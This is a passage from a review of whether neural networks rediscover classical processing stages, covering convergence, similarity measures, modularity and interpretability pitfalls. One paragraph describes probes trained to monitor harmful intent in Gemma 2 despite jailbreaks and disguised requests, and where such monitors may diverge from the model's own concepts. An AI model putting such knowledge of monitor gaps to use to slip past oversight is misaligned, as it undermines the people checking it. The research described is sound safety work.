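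1. Turning the input one step has the same effect on the sum as turning the weights one step the other way. The unit must therefore compute the same function with the turned weights as with the original ones.
2. The theorem applies to units in which two sets of weights of equal size can compute the same function only if they differ by a constant factor c of size 1. Each weight is therefore c times its neighbour.
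3. After d steps the ring is back where it started, so c^d = 1.

The only weights that satisfy all this are

W(g) = u · e^(−2πi k g / d)

for some constant u and whole number k. These are waves that fit exactly k times around the ring, the components of the Fourier transform. Modular addition has a symmetry of this kind, because the answer stays the same if one number goes up by one and the other goes down by one. That would help to explain the circles, although the theorem doesn't cover attention, which the networks in those experiments used.

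Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks on random numbers. Each training example paired a signal with a transformed copy of it, and the training rewarded equal outputs for both. Random numbers contain no edges or other regularities, so only the symmetry could shape the weights. The researchers used the learned weights to reconstruct correctly how the transformations combine. The training also pushed the weights towards the orthogonal form that the full theorem assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not that ordinary networks follow it.

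Marchetti and colleagues' theorem requires complex-valued weights, which ordinary networks don't have, and the waves it predicts cover the whole input, whereas edge filters are local. They acknowledge both limits. Sparse coding explains edge filters better. Neither theory explains much about parsing, since it isn't clear which transformations of a sentence a language model should ignore.

### Difficult tasks and few solutions

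Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that networks that solve harder tasks are more likely to resemble one another, because harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call this the contravariance principle. By their definition, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B. For example, very many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes. Cao and Yamins concede that the principle is a tautology, and that an easy task can also appear to have only one solution if, by historical accident, only one has arisen.

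Researchers could test the principle by training networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, some to separate animals from objects and others to name all 1,000 classes. Naming the class is harder by the definition, because anyone who can do it can also separate animals from objects. If difficulty causes convergence, the networks that name classes should resemble one another more than the networks that separate animals from objects do.

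Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map converts one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which single units correspond one to one. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, then in the lower one

share of units that match ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task forces the layer to use. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs 80, at least 80% of them must have a counterpart. The reason is that a ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's function at the point where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove the bend, so the other network must have a unit that bends in the same place.

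Under another theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and have no redundant units, their earlier layers are almost always strongly aligned as well. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is "probably mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave to future work whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the rare exceptions. Large networks usually have more units than they need, so the minimality condition is a serious restriction. ImageNet also seems to allow more than one method, since Brendel and Bethge's BagNets classified its photographs fairly well without using the arrangement of parts.

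### Order without linguistic stages

The architecture could produce something like the classical order even in a network with no linguistic stages. Suppose each layer combines a word's vector only with those of its immediate neighbours, so that after ℓ layers a vector depends on words up to ℓ places away. In "Maria sold the Ford because she needed cash", the vector for "sold" contains the word itself from the start, which is often enough to determine its part of speech. The vector for "Ford" can include "sold", two places away, from layer 2, so that is the earliest layer where a probe could detect its semantic role. The vector for "she" can't include "Maria", five places away, before layer 5. Probes would find parts of speech, then semantic roles, then coreference, regardless of how the network processed the words.

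BERT's attention can reach any word from the first layer, but the model could still learn to combine nearby words first. In any network, results that take several steps to compute also appear later than those that take one. The comparisons at equal context length tested part of this explanation, and constituents still came before semantic roles. A stronger test would use an invented language in which distance and the classical order conflict. For example, a word's part of speech could depend on a marker ten words away, while each pronoun sat next to the name it refers to. If probes found coreference first, distance would be the more likely cause of the order.

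Architecture may also make networks resemble one another before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. It attributes a substantial part of the similarity among trained models to their shared design. The random-weight result shows that a high similarity score doesn't require learning, but not how much of the similarity after training comes from the architecture, because training may replace the original resemblance with a different one.

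### Shared data and shared habits

Many networks learn from overlapping collections of text and images, and their designers make similar choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that work like people and that designs suited to available chips have an advantage. Both tendencies could make networks converge on similar representations even if other good solutions exist.

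Human labels are a more direct cause of networks learning the classical stages, as in speech networks trained on phone labels. Web text could have a similar but weaker effect, since it includes grammar lessons and sentences with the parts of speech marked. A language model may therefore learn some of what it represents about nouns from people's explanations of them. Researchers could test this by retraining the model without such passages and probing it again.

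Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer. The combination worked well even when one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Early image features evidently don't depend on one particular dataset, though they may depend on what photographs have in common.

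### Do networks share individual units?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, kept almost everything the same. They trained four networks based on AlexNet, with the same architecture and the same ImageNet photographs, and varied only the random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of test photographs correctly. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the unit in the same layer of another whose responses correlated with it most strongly:

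| Convolutional layer | Units with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Some units may lack a counterpart because networks divide the same work differently. One might use six units to represent faces and another five. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of several units in the other network. Good predictions required an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer up, predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of units, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

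They concluded that the networks share small groups of directions but not the particular units that represent them. This is much weaker than the one-to-one correspondence in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, perhaps because these networks have spare units. Agreement was strongest in the first layer, where the regularities of photographs explain it most clearly, and much weaker in the middle layers, where a part-based recogniser would represent parts.

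### Comparing whole layers

Researchers now mostly compare whole layers, often with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

X and Y contain the two networks' vectors for the same n inputs, one row per input, with the average of each column subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so CKA doesn't depend on which units carry the information.

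Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d numbers each, CKA comes out at about

d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, chance alone gives a similarity score of 0.09 for vectors of 100 uncorrelated numbers, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000. The numbers in real vectors are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

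Yamins and Nayebi describe another fault in CKA. Duplicating a unit in a network changes its CKA score, although the copies add no information. A low score can therefore come from a difference that doesn't affect what the networks can do.

Gröger and colleagues correct for size by shuffling. They pair one network's vector for each input with the other network's vector for a random input, recompute the score many times, and set a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. They set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that the maximum stays 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. If a study reports the score of the best pair of layers, they also use the best pair from each shuffle to set the threshold.

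### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. They suggest that networks converge because they are under pressure to solve many tasks (the contravariance principle), because larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and because networks favour simple solutions.

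*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compares networks mainly by the overlap of their nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the k inputs that each of two networks represents most similarly, then calculates the share that appears on both lists. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. The paper also compares image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks.

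The highest overlap between the two kinds of network was 0.16 out of 1. Chance alone would give k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours among n = 1,024 inputs, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction, the growth of similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that use the distances between all inputs, but it remained for measures that compare nearest neighbours. The networks placed the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. They therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

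Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even that in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 image-text pairs. Among so few, the nearest neighbour of a dog picture may be a picture of some other animal, and networks can agree on that without agreeing on finer distinctions. With more pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapsed unless k grew in proportion. It also fell when images and texts did not correspond one to one, as Huh and colleagues' theory would suggest. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share a coarse structure.

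The argument over distances is not settled either. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the overall geometry may still converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour overlap compares relations within small neighbourhoods, while CKA compares distances across the whole set. The measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so their disagreement doesn't show which difference matters.

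Supporters can point to a more demanding test, which is to translate between the vectors of different networks without any matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that recent work has done this using only the shape of each set. This would be very hard if the sets shared only a few broad groups. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the networks converge to, and notes that the choice of inputs affects the result of a comparison.

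Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the networks had found the structure of the world, because networks that make the same mistake for the same reason also agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and argues that tests should examine what a representation does in a task.

### From shared representations to classical stages

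None of these similarity scores measures whether a network represents parts of speech, phones or lanes. Two language models could score close to 1 even if neither contains a parser. They could also score low even if both encode parts of speech very well, because that information occupies a small part of each vector and a score for the whole layer mostly reflects the rest.

A more direct test would be to train a part-of-speech probe on one network, fit a linear map from a second network's vectors to those of the first without using any tags, and run the probe on the mapped vectors. If the probe still worked, the two networks would represent part of speech in a compatible way. Like ordinary probes, the test would need a control with random tags.

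The classical stages we should expect networks to rediscover also depend on the cause of convergence. Linguists group words into classes partly by the positions in which they can occur, and a network that predicts missing words learns from the same patterns. Edge detectors suit photographs whether a person or a training procedure designs them. It is unsurprising that networks agree with engineers in these cases, because the engineered stage describes a regularity in the data. By contrast, a pronunciation dictionary or a list of three-dimensional boxes around cars is partly a convenience for passing information between modules. A difficult task would force a network to rebuild one of these only if every good solution needed it, and an end-to-end speech recogniser that outputs letters is some evidence that not every solution needs a dictionary.

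*Convergence Without Understanding* reports a similar division within language models. The models' representations were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and the similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The evidence covers only one family of architectures and relies on CKA, a similarity measure with known faults. If the result holds up, separately trained networks should agree more on stages that describe the input, such as tagging, than on stages that use that description to make a decision.

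## Are the stages separate parts of the network?

Even if every trained network represented parts of speech in the same way, none would necessarily have a separate component for tagging them. Separateness is the strongest of the four claims, and it matters to engineers. Suppose a classical speech recogniser writes "night" when the speaker said "knife". An engineer can run the acoustic model alone on the recording. If it scores *n ay f* well above *n ay t*, she can look for the fault in the dictionary, the language model or the search. Installing a better language model will not change the acoustic model's scores.

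Engineers can work on one stage of a pipeline separately because it affects the others only through its output. In a shared representation, a change to the weights that improves phone recognition can damage whatever else the same vectors carry. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes the same problem in large language models, whose developers can't isolate or improve one ability without retraining and redeploying the whole system. Some networks might still develop specialised parts without being designed to, which researchers call emergent modularity.

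### Groups of strongly connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for parts using only the weights. They treated an image network as a graph, with a point for each neuron and a line between two neurons as strong as the absolute value of the weight connecting them. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the division by

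n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(X_i) is the total strength of all its neurons' connections, counting those inside the group twice. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate. Suppose two groups each have internal connections with a total strength of 4, and the connections between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each volume is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a boundary.

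Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled copies too. For networks trained on ImageNet, the n-cuts divided by 12 come to:

| Network | Trained | Average of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66% | 71% |
| VGG-16 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

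Each of these networks was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the differences were small. The low figures for Inception-V3 probably come from its architecture, which its designers built out of modules. The earlier study *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used the same measure and described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

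Filan and colleagues also tried to find out why clusters form. They trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which favours processing the two halves separately. After the researchers removed most of the weights, the gap between the trained and shuffled n-cuts was 0.11 for the same-digit task and 0.72 for the sum task. But a network that learned to read digits and count vertical lines was no more clustered than one that only counted lines, although it should have been if different regions specialised in different kinds of input.

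The method also can't identify what a group of neurons does. A cluster could correspond to a phone stage, to one half of the image, or to no function that has a name.

### Cutting out the weights for one function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They argued that neurons are the wrong unit, because a neuron can act as a mere wire that several functions share while each function uses its own weights. Their method has three steps:

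1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Attach a switch b, either 0 or 1, to every weight w, so that the network uses w × b. Train only the switches, on examples of one function, with a penalty that favours switching weights off.
3. Test the network with only the selected weights, and then with only the others.

In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input. The masks that picked out each operation's weights overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the networks had partly separated the two operations. A simple feedforward network reduced to its addition weights tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network reduced the same way tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests its two operations were more entangled.

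A second task used the same operation twice. The network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. A programmer would write one adder and call it twice. To make sharing possible, Csordás and colleagues fed the feedforward network one pair at a time, with the other pair set to zero. Accuracy after removing weights was:

| Network | Weights removed | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
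| Feedforward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice instead of reusing the same weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both route the numbers to the adder and transform them. In their experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether two functions shared inputs and outputs than on whether the functions were the same.

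The adders are separate, but not in the way pipeline stages are, because correcting a mistake in the first would leave the second unchanged, whereas a correction to a classical tagger applies to every sentence. Networks trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP" had a similar fault. Csordás and colleagues identified the weights needed for a set of examples that left out certain combinations of commands but contained enough to work out the rules. With only those weights, the network did much worse on the missing combinations, so the full network had evidently relied on extra weights for them.

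In networks that sorted photographs into ten classes, the researchers found weights needed to recognize only one class. Removing the weights for "airplane" made the networks misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often appear against blue backgrounds. These networks had partly divided the work by class, whereas the classical vision pipeline divided it by stage and used the same edge features for every class.

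### Subtasks inside a single task

Addition and multiplication each have their own answer, while a pipeline stage produces an output that only the next stage receives. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested networks on a task closer to a pipeline. They showed networks four images, each containing two shapes. In three, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the image that broke this rule. The network could have learned "inside" and "touching" separately and combined them, or learned a single template for the combination.

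The researchers trained a mask to find the weights for "inside" and then tested the network on two sets of examples. The odd image broke the rule only because the shape was not inside in the first set, and only because the shapes did not touch in the second. If "inside" has its own weights, the selected weights should do better on the first set, and the network without them should do better on the second. For a small four-layer version of BERT, the rules were grammatical, such as having both a singular subject and a singular verb.

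The results in BERT and ResNet-50 mostly fit the expected pattern. In ResNet-50 networks that judged contact and the number of shapes, contact had its own small set of weights, but number was spread more widely. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so a mask, like a probe, could solve part of the task itself. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on networks with random weights. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from this control. They excluded vision transformers, which never learned the task well enough. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in BERT but not in the vision models.

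These are the most relevant results for the pipeline question, because nobody trained the networks on the subtasks alone. But the "inside" and "touching" judgements don't need each other's output, whereas later stages of a classical pipeline depend on earlier ones. If BERT contained a tagger that fed a parser, removing the tagger's weights should damage both tagging and parsing, while removing the parser's weights should leave tagging intact. A mask experiment could test for this asymmetry, but researchers would have to specify both stages in advance, a requirement that Lepori and colleagues name as a limit of their method.

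### Faces and objects

The human brain processes faces and other objects in different areas. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* describes how Dobs, Martinez, Kell and Kanwisher trained a convolutional network with a single pathway to recognise both, and similar specialisation emerged inside it. *A tale of two lexica* describes another part of the work, which compared two networks of the same design. The network trained on faces was worse at sorting objects than the one trained on objects, and the reverse also held. The specialisation therefore probably arises because the two tasks need different features.

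That reason applies less well to pipeline stages. Knowing that "sold" is a verb helps find its subject, so a network would gain little from separating tagging and parsing.

Units that respond to faces are weak evidence that a network has learned a separate part for processing them. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues reported finding such units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had never been trained and whose weights they had randomly permuted. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites other work in which networks with random weights could classify images. Showing that training created a face module therefore requires comparing the network with an untrained one and testing whether removing the units harms face recognition more than object recognition.

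### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a network and measuring the damage works as a test only if the rest of the network behaves as before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that it doesn't. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", through a DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution, which they obtained by applying the logit lens to its output alone. The second was the drop in the top word's score when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt.

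Removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers above, so the drop should be at least as large as the contribution. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more than it had before. Some of the late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score:

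drop in score = direct contribution − compensation

If a layer adds 3 points to the score for "baseball" and later layers make up 70% of that when it is removed, the score drops by only 0.9. An experimenter who measured only this drop would greatly underestimate the layer's effect in the intact model.

Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out because they had trained their model without dropout. They conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness.

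Compensation, in which other layers take over the work of a deleted one, could also explain why language models tolerate the deletion of whole layers so well. It makes stages hard to locate and responsibility for an answer hard to assign. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that produces the answer in the intact network or the layers that would take over if it were removed. This question doesn't arise in a classical recogniser, because no other stage takes over when the dictionary is missing.

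Layers also counteract one another when nobody has removed anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to a model's representation, using

cosine similarity = (c_i · c_{i+1}) / (|c_i| |c_{i+1}|)

where c_i is what layer i adds. The value is 0 if the two additions are unrelated and negative if the later one partly reverses the earlier one. In five of seven families of open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, it averaged about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged as training went on. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it.

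Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate features and the next layers removing the unsuitable ones, much as BERT seemed to revise its early decisions. On this view, a probe that finds a part-of-speech label at layer 10 may have found a candidate that layer 11 partly removes. A pipeline stage, by contrast, passes on a finished output that later stages do not change.

### Models built from experts

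Many recent language models are built with separate parts. These mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The experts aren't assigned tasks in advance, so training could in principle make one of them a tagger.

Wang and colleagues review earlier studies in which the experts in mixture-of-experts models often specialised in surface patterns such as prepositions or punctuation. These patterns are closer to a tagger's categories than to subjects such as biology, but the experts still can't be used alone, because every text contains prepositions and punctuation. When the researchers kept only the quarter of a standard model's experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on exam questions in that subject fell by about 10 points. It fell by about 15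 when they kept only an eighth.

EMO, their own model, learned under one additional constraint. For each training document, the router averages its preferences over all T tokens and picks a pool of d experts:

pool = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σ p_t

where p_t is the router's probabilities for token t. Every token in the document must then choose its 8 experts from that pool, whose size varies at random from document to document. Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts that are useful for the same subject end up working together, although nobody labels the subjects. EMO lost only about 1 point with a quarter of its experts and 3 with an eighth. With all its experts, it roughly matched the standard model on the exam questions (42.8% against 42.4%) but did slightly worse on school maths problems (12.0% against 13.9%).

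Training can thus encourage separation, and the method affects what kind of parts emerge. Filan and colleagues had tried a cruder approach, strengthening the starting weights within randomly chosen groups of neurons and weakening those between groups. In simple fully connected networks, this lowered the n-cut after training and pruning from 8.9 to 5.8 without reducing accuracy, but it had little effect in convolutional networks. Random groups have no function to test, whereas EMO's groups correspond to subjects. Neither method produced pipeline stages, which process inputs on every subject in sequence.

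In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that ordinary experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. This description lies between specialisation by subject and by word type. It is based on labels that a language model gave to hundreds of experts, using texts that activated them strongly. They also trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, from only a few neurons. A single neuron in the best expert was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while models without experts usually needed more neurons.

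The study's design favours the experts in two ways. The study chose the best expert in the whole model for each concept, and a model with many experts has more chances of a good match than one with a single feed-forward network per layer. It also probed each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent there, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Even a neuron that reliably marks adjectives within one expert would not be a tagger, because other experts process the remaining words.

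The answer is less settled for models that handle images as well as text. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) says it is unclear whether experts in such models specialise at all, and introduces a method for identifying specialists from the router's weights.

EMO comes closest to restoring the benefits of an interface, since a group of its experts can be tested, and even used, without the others. Replacing a group is harder because one expert in each layer is always active and all subjects share the attention layers. A new group of maths experts would have to work with representations that the rest of the model also shapes and uses.

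## Does searching for classical stages explain a network or mislead the researcher?

Nearly every experiment on rediscovered stages starts from a category that predates the network, such as noun, phone or lane. The category gives researchers something to measure, but it also limits what they can find. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters.

### What a known category makes possible

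Known categories come with labelled data. Bondielli and colleagues could look for parts of speech in Llama 3 because linguists had already tagged a large corpus, but nobody has tagged one for categories that only a network uses. Known categories also lead to testable claims. Tenney and colleagues claimed that BERT follows a particular order, so Slobodkin and colleagues could check whether the order depends on the length of the examples, and Niu and colleagues could check whether it depends on how one averages the layers. A claim that BERT "gradually builds up meaning" would have given them little to test. A result about nouns also means much the same to linguists and engineers, and in Dutch and English.

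A probe for a known property can also be a practical tool. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also put dangerous-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as asking for synonyms of its key words, so that a probe couldn't succeed by spotting those words alone. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on a harder test with datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. Smith and colleagues expect that such probes could already monitor leading models with little computation.

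Probes can also help researchers edit a network. Jeon and colleagues used a probe's directions to change driving policies' plans in about six cases out of ten.

However, a probe's success as a monitor doesn't show that the network itself has the category being monitored. Smith and colleagues note that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, and that the probe's direction may combine many other concepts. Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders to edit language models, replied to their post that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability at all. Another commenter imagined that the model's own concept is "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the human one. A probe trained on human labels finds the best match for the human concept, which is what monitoring requires. To predict what the model itself will do, a researcher would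 also need to know where the two concepts differ.

### The streetlight effect

Researchers show the streetlight effect when they find only what their existing categories and tools make easy to look for. A part-of-speech probe with 17 possible tags gives one of them to every word, whatever else the network is computing. Even high accuracy that survives a control task doesn't show whether tagging is half of what a layer does or a hundredth.

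Researchers can be misled even without a list of categories, because people can read familiar meanings into almost any selection of examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through the 12-layer BERT. They picked the ten sentences from each of four collections that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only the Quora questions would probably have reported a neuron for song titles, and one with only the Wikipedia passages would probably have reported a neuron for dates.

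Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron learned a specific function. In image networks, by contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did. But they scored each unit on one fixed set of labelled images, so they could not have detected a meaning that changed with the dataset.

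Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, which a linear classifier can easily tell apart, so the most extreme sentences in each collection come from different regions. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are often neighbours with a common subject. The annotators added to the problem, as one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

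Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four collections. Chance alone would produce a steady rise or fall 1.7% of the time in a single collection, and almost never in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

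*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that narrower neurons may escape the illusion. It examines neurons that each promote one next word, and finds that the texts that activate them most come from at least two parts of a varied collection. Two is a small number, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be most active in only one kind of text. But a neuron's effect on the next word is a better basis for naming it than a reader's impression of ten sentences.

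### How much does an explanation cover?

A researcher can try to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. In a language model, she can replace a layer's vectors with versions rebuilt from the explained parts only, and then with zeros:

share lost = (loss with rebuilt vectors − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the rebuilt vectors and reaches 10.0 with zeros, the explanation misses 0.4 / 8.0, or 5%, of the increase caused by zeros. This small percentage can make the explanation look more complete than it is, because a model with zeros in the middle is useless and almost any explanation looks good by comparison. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 could still turn a good model into a much weaker one.

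The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues comes closest to such a measure for the classical categories, but it doesn't intervene in the network. A natural next step would be to rebuild BERT's vectors from grammar and vocabulary alone, feed them back in, and see how many words BERT still predicts correctly.

A high share doesn't guarantee that the explanation has the right parts. In modular addition, the formula of Nanda and colleagues fitted the outputs closely, but later work suggests that they misidentified the intermediate step. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this problem using data whose parts they knew. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial vectors of 100 numbers. Each vector was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200.

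When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, while another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about two-thirds of the variance. These features were independent of one another, and those in a real network probably aren't, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct vectors fairly well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

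### Categories learned from the network

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of categories, but somebody still has to judge whether a learned feature means anything. With tens of thousands of features, researchers usually leave this to a language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a common version of the procedure:

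1. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description of the feature.
2. It then receives other texts with some words marked, and uses the description to decide whether the marks fit the feature.
3. The score is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it makes no mistakes.

They applied this to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In the smallest models, features from the random copies scored noticeably lower than those from the trained models, but in the largest, the scores overlapped. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell close to chance. A network with random weights evidently keeps enough of its input's structure for an autoencoder to find features that a language model can describe.

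The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different words:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the activation that falls on word i. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds only to "knife" has H = 0, while one that responds equally to "knife", "fork", "spoon" and "plate" has H = 2. In trained models, H rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low, so their features responded mostly to one word or a few. Training therefore had an effect that the description score missed. A study that finds "determiner" features should run the same control, because a feature for the word "the" could appear in a trained or a random network.

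In a related check on Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues kept one part of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. The best of these versions nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on classifying texts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). The trained parts could adapt to the random ones, which makes the result less damaging to autoencoders, but it still shows that an autoencoder can score well on the standard tests without having found the network's own features.

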